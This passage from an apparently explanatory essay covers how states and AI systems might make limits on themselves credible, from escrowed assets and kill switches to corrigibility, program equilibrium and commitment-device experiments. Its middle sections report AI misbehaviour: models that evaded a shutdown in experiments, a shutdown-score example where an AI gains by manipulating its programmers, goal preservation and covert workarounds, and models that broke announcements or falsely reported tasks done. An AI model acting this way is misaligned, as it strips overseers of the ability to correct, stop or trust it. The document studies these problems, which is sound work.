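Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising options. The United States could place assets in *escrow*, where an independent third party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its word. The deposit would give even an aggressive government a reason to hold back, and it wouldn't rely on voters or foreign opinion to impose the penalty.

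If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed day, it can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that it deposit something it could keep using, such as AI chips. It would house the chips in a country over which it had little control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

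Congress is unlikely to approve a deposit large enough to still matter to a country transformed by AI. Patell and Guest mention that the deposit could rise with the American economy, or could consist of things that AI won't make more abundant, such as treasured historical objects. But each payment into a rising deposit is a new decision, so a government that has begun to think about attacking can stop paying.

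The United States might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at once. As Schelling's example of the seller suggests, the United States could also threaten or bribe the holder into releasing the deposit. A host country that depends on American trade or protection would find it hard to refuse. The best holder would be one that the United States could neither overpower nor bribe, but there may be no such holder once the United States has a decisive advantage.

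An automatic penalty would not need anyone willing to impose it. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut power to important American military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognize the result. The sanctions formally returned without anyone's consent, but states still had to decide whether to apply them. A power switch would not depend on such decisions, though a rival might learn to trigger it with a false alarm.

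### Making the attack impossible

A *foreclosure guarantee* would remove the option of trampling, as a cap on growth does in the two-period example. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the U.S. government asks. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear a power shift or a type shift.

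A guarantee of restraint faces severe technical obstacles. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and someone who has a system's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo its refusals. Dangerous abilities may also arise as a by-product of general ones, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Even a system that never designs a weapon may make discoveries in physics or biology that people can turn into one. The guarantee would have to cover these discoveries too, and any successors the systems help build.

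A rival would also need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help to trample it, and that there are no others. The second is probably harder, because inspectors can't visit a data center they don't know about. Patell and Guest think ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Americans also would not want inspectors to learn how to build the systems, since that would help the rival catch up.

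They also discuss *active shields*, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the arsenal, because the United States could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Their sensors would also have to withstand deception by both sides, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. It would be simpler to make a missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace, because it would only have to detect its location.

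Under foreclosure, other states would thus have to check what the United States has built rather than predict what it will want. That is easier in principle, but nobody can yet do the checking. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to most of these stronger measures.

### What the rival doesn't know

Restraint is hardest to show when the rival is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it and that it will want to use it. Real governments are likely to doubt all three, which can make this much easier. Suppose a rival will tolerate a 20% chance of being trampled. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of using that advantage is 20% or less. If the rival instead thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible,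 and a 60% chance that the United States will get it if it is, it sees a 30% chance of facing a dominant United States. The rival will then hold off even if it thinks a dominant United States would trample it two times out of three.

In that situation, quite weak measures might make the difference. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or hold regular talks so that its rivals can watch for a change in its aims. Patell and Guest concede that each alone is probably inadequate, and suggest combining several. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years also needs the promise to last only that long.

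But the rival's doubts make an attack less attractive to it without restricting American leaders, so peace of this kind is weak evidence of a binding limit. The doubts may also fade as AI improves. Some measures could even remove them, since special rules for AI-designed weapons would be a sign that such weapons were on the way.

Uncertainty can also frighten a rival that would otherwise have stayed calm. A government that can't see what American AI systems can do may overestimate them, or assume that the state controls whatever a company has built. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. Openness would correct such mistakes, but it would also reveal any real American lead.

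### Binding through institutions

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry is more hopeful that a dominant state can bind itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he argued that a state which emerges from a major war far stronger than the others can make its power acceptable to them by joining them in institutions that limit that power. The weaker states get a say in its decisions and some protection against being dominated or abandoned. The leading state gives up some freedom in return for an order that suits it and may last after its power declines. His main example is the United States after 1945, which helped create NATO and the economic institutions planned at Bretton Woods. American democracy also helped, in his view, because allies could see how Washington made decisions and lobby to influence them.

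Ikenberry thinks such institutions become harder to leave over time, as governments and businesses build their plans around them. If so, they have an advantage over a fixed deposit, because as a country grows, it can have more to lose by breaking the limit it accepted.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, reply that institutions reflect the power of the states that set them up. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have little effect of their own. Randall Schweller, reviewing Ikenberry's book in 2001, doubted that they restrain a leading state when its important interests are at stake. American conduct gives the realists some support. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central American obligation under the Bretton Woods system. In 2003 the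 United States invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's approval. It remained a member of the IMF and the United Nations, so these institutions restrained it less than its long membership suggests.

An institution may be useful even if it doesn't bind its members. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes between institutions' roles in creating commitments and in serving as costly signals, and either could explain why joining one reassures other states. Western Europeans may have learned a good deal from American concessions in the 1940s about the government they were dealing with, but they could learn much less about a president who would take office eighty years later.

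On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The United States had previously left the Paris agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. Its membership changed depending on who won its elections, as one would expect of a limit that a new government with different aims can undo.

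The required notice delayed the withdrawals but did not prevent them. When Congress approved membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the United States paid what it owed for the current year. The payment condition did not prevent withdrawal either. The United States left after more than 77 years as a member, with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

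These withdrawals are only limited evidence against Ikenberry. Many of the 66 organizations were small technical bodies, and an administration tends to leave first the organizations where it expects to lose least. NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which matter most to his argument, were not on the list. The withdrawals do count against the idea that leaving institutions in general becomes too damaging for a leading state. They also bear on Patell and Guest's problem, because a rival asked to rely on an American signature would have to consider the next president as well as the current one.

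The institutions Ikenberry describes reassured countries that belonged to them, had votes or vetoes in them and wanted American protection. A rival outside them would have less reason to feel reassured. It would have no say in how the United States used an advantage, and might reasonably see a tighter Western alliance as a greater danger.

In 2023 Congress tried to make one such limit harder to lift. It barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. This protects membership better than a notice period does, because the president can't meet the requirement alone. But the treaty lets each member decide what action is necessary when another is attacked, so a president could stay in the alliance and still do very little to defend its members.

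## AI systems that could remove their own limits

A president who wants to take the United States out of NATO has to persuade senators. An AI system's limits may be part of its own software, and if it becomes capable enough, it could remove them without persuading anyone. Its developers therefore need an off switch that the system will still let them use after it has learned how to stop them.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this property its name. A *corrigible* system cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. It lets them change it or shut it down, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. It also keeps them able to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. (Words like "want" and "goal" here describe which outcomes a system's choices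 favor, and imply nothing about feelings.)

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds it puzzling that a corrigible system far more capable than people would accept constraints it could overcome. The closest precedent Rost finds is the Roman dictator, who held full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, his society expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. None of these conditions need hold for an AI system far more capable than its overseers.

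### Three ways the limit might hold

Rost considers three reasons why such a system might stay within its limits, and finds a problem with each.

| Why the limit holds | The problem |
|---|---|
| The system values the limit | Developers would have to give it that value, which is the original problem of matching an AI system's goals to what people intend |
| The design makes evasion impossible, however capable the system is | Nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable |
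| The system lacks the ability to evade the limit | This contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than its overseers |

A weak system's inability to get past a limit may be a perfectly good safeguard. But a record of staying within the limit doesn't show whether the system values it or just can't get past it.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A system smarter than people might find a way around a barrier that looked solid to them. Ulysses also wanted to get free and couldn't, but tying him up worked because his crew didn't have to outwit him to do it.

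Rost adds a possible fourth reason. A capable system might conclude that human trust helps it do its work, and accept correction to keep that trust. Rost leaves open whether this differs from valuing the limit. If the system values trust only because it is useful, it will have less reason to accept correction as it comes to need people less.

### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. Suppose a system scores 100 if it finishes its task, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers press the button first. If they do, it shuts down and gets a separate score. It could also manipulate them to make the chance of a press either 10% or 90%, but this would lower its task score by 5 points. Its average score depends on the score for shutting down.

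| Score for shutting down | Leaves the programmers alone | Makes a press unlikely | Makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 140 | 120 | 99.5 | 135.5 |

If shutting down scores only 60, the system does best by preventing the programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If it scores 140, the system does best by getting them to press it, and might do something harmful to alarm them. The system leaves them alone only when shutting down scores about the same as continuing its task.

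A shutdown score of 100 is too low if the system becomes more capable and its task is now worth 200. Leaving the programmers alone then yields 150 on average, while making them unlikely to press the button yields 185.5. Like a fixed forfeit, a fixed shutdown score stops working as a system becomes more capable. Designers could make the score follow the value of the task, but a system that is exactly indifferent to shutdown has no reason to use any resources to repair the button or to put one into the systems it builds.

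*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested a related design on small agents in a simulated set of rooms. Each agent predicted the total reward it would get by rejecting a shutdown signal. It received that amount whether it accepted or rejected the signal, plus a bonus for accepting. In two tests the agents accepted shutdown 89% and 92% of the time, which is about as often as they could, because the signal arrived only 90% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the tests could not cover deception because the simulation contained nobody to deceive.

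Theory suggests that harder cases will need more complicated designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria set by Soares and colleagues, across a broad class of settings in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. The proof does not rule out designs that avoid combining everything into one score.

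Another approach is to leave the system unsure of its objective. It then has a reason to accept correction, because a person's attempt to switch it off is evidence about what it should be doing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this works only if the system's uncertainty is well calibrated and people's interventions are a reasonably good guide to the objective.

Uncertainty can fail to make a system defer to people. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, which might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. A system's uncertainty is also likely to shrink as it learns, so its reason to defer may fade as it grows stronger.

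### Why a system might keep its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument that a capable system would protect its goals. A system that considers replacing its goal has to judge the replacement by its current goal. His example (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) is an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them. Judged by its current goal, the change would be a disaster, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

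This would protect a system against a type shift, but it protects a self-imposed limit only if the limit is among the system's goals. If a chess program's only goal is to win games, a rule against modifying its own code is just an obstacle. Omohundro suggests that the program might get around the rule without breaking it, by building other agents to do the forbidden computation or by adding a new layer of software on top of the old code and changing that instead.

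The argument also implies that a system given the wrong goal has as much reason to keep it as it would have to keep the right one, even if it fully understands what its programmers meant.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the general argument proves as much as people think. A system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, may outweigh its reasons to stay switched on. Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

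Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how or why to shut down, so unclear instructions probably caused much of it. But stopping would not have set a model back much in any of these tasks, so obedience here is weak evidence of how a system with large plans of its own would behave.

### Changing a goal to keep a promise

Omohundro allows that a system may sometimes gain by changing its goals. For example, it might add a desire for revenge and show this to a rival to deter an attack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the idea to promises. They imagine programmers who are considering switching off an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason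 to keep the promise once they were no longer a threat. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips.

Suppose the system has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal, and would then make 1,000 paperclips. With the new goal, it would be sure to survive and would make 500. Judged by its old goal, the change raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 500. When the system later becomes strong enough to break the promise, its new goal gives it no reason to. People can't choose their desires like this, which is why Kavka's toxin puzzle is hard for them. A program that could rewrite its goals might change itself so that it drinks the toxin.

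A system has a reason to change its goal in this way only while it depends on others who can see at least part of its goals, so one that already dominates everyone gains nothing by it. The programmers also need to know that the change is permanent. Miller and colleagues point out that the old system might have hidden a mechanism that later restores its original goal. In their story, even the reformed system can't be sure there is no such mechanism, because its earlier self might have given it false memories, so it spends a great deal of effort searching its own code for one.

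### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how software can make a promise binding without changing what its owner wants. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both defect and get 1.

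Suppose instead that each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's code before it outputs a move. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so the other player's payoff depends on whether he submits the same program.

| The other player's program | What happens | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
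| An identical copy | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperate | He cooperates and the first program defects | 0 |
| Always defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Anything else | The first program defects | At most 1 |

The second player does best by submitting a copy, and so does the first. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only his own. Neither player needs to trust the other or expect to meet him again.

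A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because one extra space in the text makes two copies differ, and both then defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a program that instead cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first.

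*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The random cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If its probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

This depends on the computer running the same code that the other program read. If a player could swap his program after the reading, he could submit the copying program, get the other side to cooperate, then switch to "always defect" and collect 5. A player who foresaw this wouldn't cooperate, and both would get 1 again. In Tennenholtz's setup, the shared computer prevents the swap. Each player is bound because he has given up the power to change his program, much as Ulysses gave up control of his ropes.

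Making the code unchangeable may still not be enough to make a promise binding. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, observes that a system could arrange something in its surroundings before it lets others inspect it. The inspected code would then contain nothing that breaks the promise, but a second program elsewhere would be set up to break it.

Today's AI systems are also much harder to read than a two-line program, because their behavior comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote. Duclaux and colleagues find that cooperation grows with transparency in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, so partial understanding may still help. Leskelä suggests that a far more powerful system could act as an arbitrator and check what others intend. But greater power may not be enough, since people have some 86 billion neurons each and still can't fully explain a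 worm that has 302. It's also unclear what would limit an arbitrator that much stronger than everyone else.

### Limits on successors

A limit on one system does little if that system helps build another without the limit. Soares and colleagues therefore require a corrigible system to create only corrigible systems. For the same reason, a foreclosure guarantee between states would have to cover successors too.

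Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a system might choose not to build a stronger successor, since it would have the same trouble controlling the successor as people have controlling AI. Suppose a paperclip-making system copies its goal into a more capable one, and each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. The two then compete for steel, and the newer one will probably win. Salib predicted that systems of roughly human ability would therefore prefer to stop improving for a while. No such pause has happened, and his argument does not apply to a system that helps build its successor because its developers tell it to.

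Limits can also wear away gradually. *SAHOO* (2026) warns that small departures from the intended goals may compound over repeated rounds of self-improvement. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing a limit on intact, the limit has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. A check that caught and repaired nine failures in ten would raise this to about 90%. But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that self-improvement can alter the safeguards themselves, for instance by loosening the standard a new version has to meet. Someone has to verify the guarantees again after each round, and a system that has already lost the limit is poorly suited to do this.

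If every system passes on its limits perfectly, every later system will inherit any mistake in the first one's limits. For example, if developers forbid a system to work on dangerous viruses, its distant successors might be unable to help with a vaccine. Corrigibility avoids this by passing down a willingness to accept correction, so that people can change the particular limits. But those people can then lift the limits too, so the limits last only as long as those people refuse to lift them.

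### The dangers of being able to commit

A system that can bind itself can also commit to doing something bad. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players' own strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold him to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1. One player could therefore submit a program that defects half the time if the other player always cooperates, and defects all the time otherwise. The first player would get 4 on average and the second 1.5. The second would accept this because refusing would leave him with 1.

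An obvious defense against extortion is to commit to never giving in. In Miller and colleagues' story, the AI system rewrites its goals so that yielding to blackmail would be extremely bad for it. This deters a blackmailer who finds out in time, but if he has already bound himself to carry out his threat, both sides lose. Leskelä mentions the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, but the drivers crash if both do it at the same moment.

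Leskelä thinks cooperative promises may be easier to make credible than threats, because checking a complex system's intentions takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat can refuse to take part. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because anyone can see how they work. They suit destructive threats better than complicated trades, but they can go off by mistake.

A system's record of kept promises gives limited protection. When the stakes grow over time, as Leskelä notes, a system has good reason to be honest while the stakes are low, even if it will break its promises later.

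*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that nobody can later change. Leskelä describes a hopeful version in which AI systems settle into lasting cooperation and no longer need a costly arbitrator. But the same commitments would also preserve the bargain that gives one side 4 and the other 1.5. Early agreements may also reflect what the systems knew and wanted when they were least experienced, as if 11-year-old Mark had vowed to avoid girls for life. Miller and colleagues describe a more gradual loss, in which fierce competition leads each system to give up a little more of its original goal to make others trust or fear it, until all of them have almost the same goals.

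### Whether language models keep their word

Recent experiments test whether language models do what they have announced, which is a much weaker constraint than binding code. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games where breaking a promise carried no penalty. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning it in their written reasoning. But the researchers had assigned the promises, so the result is weak evidence about limits a model sets for itself.

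In a further experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose their own announcements. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In groups of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but 62% in one where a player had to volunteer to give up part of its reward. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the models had usually described the deviation in their private plans.

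In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama models announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, which left everyone better off than if they had kept their word. Experience sometimes made models more likely to do what they had announced. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of that game and only 6% in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12% and 28%. Because the two experiments used different models and formats, they can't show whether models are better at keeping promises they choose than promises they are assigned.

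Some promises fail because the model has no means of keeping them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests, such as one for a reminder the next morning. A chatbot with no scheduling tool can't send that reminder, because it runs only when the user writes. Without a scheduler, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for the more advanced GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. Even with a scheduler, every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

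## Experiments on chosen limits and imposed ones

Psychologists and economists have compared chosen limits with imposed ones by giving people the same task and varying who sets the limit. The researchers randomly assign who gets to choose, so on average the choosers are no fonder of limits than the other participants. The best-known experiment of this kind is about deadlines.

### Deadlines

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch gave participants three weeks to find spelling and grammar mistakes in three texts. They paid 10 cents for each mistake found and took off $1 for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, and another had a single deadline at the end. A third group set its own deadlines in advance, with the same penalty for missing them. Many chose early deadlines, although they could have put all three on the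 last day.

The group with imposed deadlines found the most mistakes, ran the fewest days late and earned the most. The group that set its own deadlines came second, and the group with only a final deadline did worst. This suggests that people know they need limits but set them badly. It is weaker evidence about who should set a limit, because the imposed and self-set deadlines also fell on different days. Bisin and Hyndman (2014) read the study as showing that evenly spaced deadlines helped people whether or not they had chosen them.

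The result has not held up. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people, doubling both the pay and the penalty. The three groups did not differ reliably in mistakes found, days late or earnings. The study had enough people for a 90% chance of detecting differences as large as the original ones, and a nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier gave virtually the same results. The replication appeared in July 2026 in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original.

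About nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadlines still chose early ones, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But many people never handed in their work. Even the group with imposed deadlines, which submitted the most, turned in only 52% of its texts. The original study implies that everyone finished.

The replication was not an exact copy, because the original researchers no longer had the instructions and participants worked on a screen instead of on paper. These changes affected all three groups alike, so they seem unlikely to have removed the differences between them. Hyndman and Bisin also point out that the payments reported in 2002 don't match the stated payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money.

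In an earlier experiment, described in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman had students alphabetize three long lists of letter strings within two weeks, for $15 a list. Here a student who missed a deadline could no longer earn the money for that list. Students with no early deadlines completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with imposed deadlines and 36.8% for those who could set their own.

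Early deadlines seem to have done harm because the students underestimated the task. They put the chance of finishing all three lists at 83% to 90%. They tended to start shortly before a deadline, which left them no time to correct their mistakes. Students who started a list within a few hours of the deadline had less than a 50% chance of completing it, compared with 70% or more for those who started at least a week ahead.

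Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study that found a similar effect. In it, Burger, Charness and Lynham offered students $95 for spending 75 hours in a study room over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

In the experiments where some people set their own deadlines, nobody could move a deadline once the work had begun. The experiments therefore tested whether it matters who sets a limit, but not whether it matters who can lift it. Later evidence suggests that it made little difference who set the deadline, and in two of the experiments people did better without early deadlines.

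### Rules that people vote for

A group that chooses a rule may obey it better than a group that has the same rule forced on it. This could be because choosing the rule changes how people behave, or because the group that chose it contains more people who would have behaved well under any rule. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to separate these two explanations.

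In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new random pairing each round. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to impose a fine that would cut a lone defector's points from 60 to 48. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided it, then played ten more rounds.

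The fine was too weak to enforce cooperation by itself. A student who expected his partner to defect would still get 40 points by defecting and only 10 by cooperating. Cooperating was the better choice only if he thought his partner was at least 94% likely to cooperate too.

| How the student had voted | Cooperated when the group's vote brought in the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
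|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

These figures are for the first round after the vote. The 22-point gap in the bottom row is partly due to who was in each group. Of the students under a voted fine, 76% had supported it, compared with 52% of those under an imposed one, and supporters cooperated more. The researchers knew how everyone had voted, even when the votes didn't count, so they could compare supporters across the two groups. The fine worked much better among supporters when the vote had brought it in, but how it was introduced made no difference among opponents at first.

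If the groups with an imposed fine had contained as many supporters as the groups that voted for one, about 54% of their members would have cooperated. So about 4 points of the 22-point gap in cooperation come from the mix of people and 18 from how the group got the rule. Among supporters, the advantage of a voted fine lasted through all ten rounds, ranging from 20 to 32 points.

Students also learn from a successful vote that others in their group want the fine, which might be why they cooperate. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students and told some of them that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine. When the computer then imposed it, 62.5% of its supporters cooperated, well below 82%. By this measure, the information accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

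Other results in the same study are less clear. In groups that had split two against two, chance alone decided whether there was a fine and who imposed it. Average cooperation over the ten rounds was 52% with a voted fine and 44% with an imposed one. With so few groups, that gap could easily be luck. The effect also came almost entirely from supporters with lower scores on the mathematics part of a college entrance test. Among those with higher scores, 77% cooperated under a voted fine and 76% under an imposed one.

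Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, review the experiments on whether people cooperate more under rules they have voted for. They list more than twenty papers that found a benefit and about fifteen that found no benefit, mixed results or harm. In the second group, Gallier (2020) found that a penalty adopted by vote made its supporters contribute more to a common pot, but made the people they had outvoted contribute less by about the same amount. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the benefit is not an established pattern, and suspect that it depends partly on a country's political culture.

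Voting also seems to work partly as a signal to other people. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment in which the benefit was much larger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, where a single vote reveals less. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) used a new method to confirm the effect in the 2010 data, but found no effect in a task where nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort.

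That task is closer to the position of an agent that limits itself alone and can't use a rule to signal to partners it needs. The prisoner's dilemma is closer to a treaty among a few states that each want the others to keep it. Even there, the experiments probably understate how much people dislike some imposed rules, because a fine from a computer is unlikely to cause the resentment that a rival's demand would.

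### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

Economists have also tested commitment devices outside the laboratory. They offer a device to randomly chosen people and compare all of them, including those who decline, with people who weren't offered it. That way, a difference between the two groups can't be due to who chose to accept.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank to test a savings account that locked customers' money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The researchers offered the account to 710 of the 1,777 existing or former clients in the study, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers suggested that they would become less patient as a payment drew near were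 more likely to open an account, which is consistent with wanting protection from their own temptation.

The lock may also have protected savers from other people. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the offer led married women with little say over household spending to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who can't withdraw her money can't give it to her husband. Schelling's negotiator benefits in the same way when Congress has fixed his position.

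Smokers who can't block their own access to cigarettes can still make smoking expensive. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of smokers accepted, but those offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group.

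If the offer affected only the smokers who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), a large effect for a contract with no reward. Still, nearly three in four of those who signed would have had the same result without it. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company offering similar contracts online, and that Zinman advised it.

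The smokers also took a surprise test at twelve months, six months after the contract had ended, and the difference remained. Some had probably lost much of their craving while their deposits were at risk, so the limit outlasted its penalty by changing what they wanted. Here the type shift helped the limit, which may happen only with habits such as smoking, where going without something makes it easier to refuse.

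These trials show that a device can change behavior, but not that people have to choose it themselves for it to work. Testing this would require a third group whose savings the bank locked without asking, and neither trial had one.

### Penalties that are too weak

People who design their own penalty may make it too small. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* tested another savings account in the Philippines. Clients promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for defaulting. About 27% of those offered the account took it. The account greatly increased average savings, but 55% of the clients who opened one defaulted and lost money. John thinks many chose penalties too weak to overcome their temptation.

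A weak penalty can leave a saver worse off than no penalty. Suppose she expects skipping a deposit to be worth 100 pesos to her, so she sets the penalty at 150. When the deposit falls due, skipping turns out to be worth 200, so she skips it and pays the 150. Without a penalty she would also have skipped the deposit, but she would have kept the 150 pesos. A penalty of 250 would have led her to make the deposit.

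In John's data, people who seemed well aware of their weak self-control were less likely to open the account and, if they did, less likely to default. So the savers at greatest risk of default were those who knew their self-control was weak but underestimated the problem.

People can also overestimate their need for a limit. Bisin and Hyndman fitted a model of temptation to their data and found strong temptation to delay among some students who had one list to alphabetize, but none among those who had three. Yet between a third and three-fifths of the students who could set deadlines for three lists chose an early deadline for the first list. They did not seem to want it as a reminder, since more students set early deadlines when the researchers offered email reminders in a further session.

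Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested how well people understand such contracts in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), a study of 1,248 gym members. Members could take money with no conditions or accept a contract that paid the same amount only if they met a target for visits. Many chose the contracts, which made them exercise more. But about half of those who accepted a contract to visit the gym more often also accepted one to visit less often, and someone with a clear idea of their own temptation would be unlikely to want both.

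Information that made members more aware of their self-control problems reduced their demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off overall, and that paying them for each visit would have raised attendance at a lower cost to them. Accepting a binding limit is therefore weak evidence that someone needs or understands it. Some people may accept one just because they find it hard to refuse a plan that sounds virtuous.

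### A limit that savers could lift

Unlike almost all the other devices, a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow lets people drop their commitment whenever they like. Under the plan, which Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay raise into their retirement savings. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after their fourth raise. Their average savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

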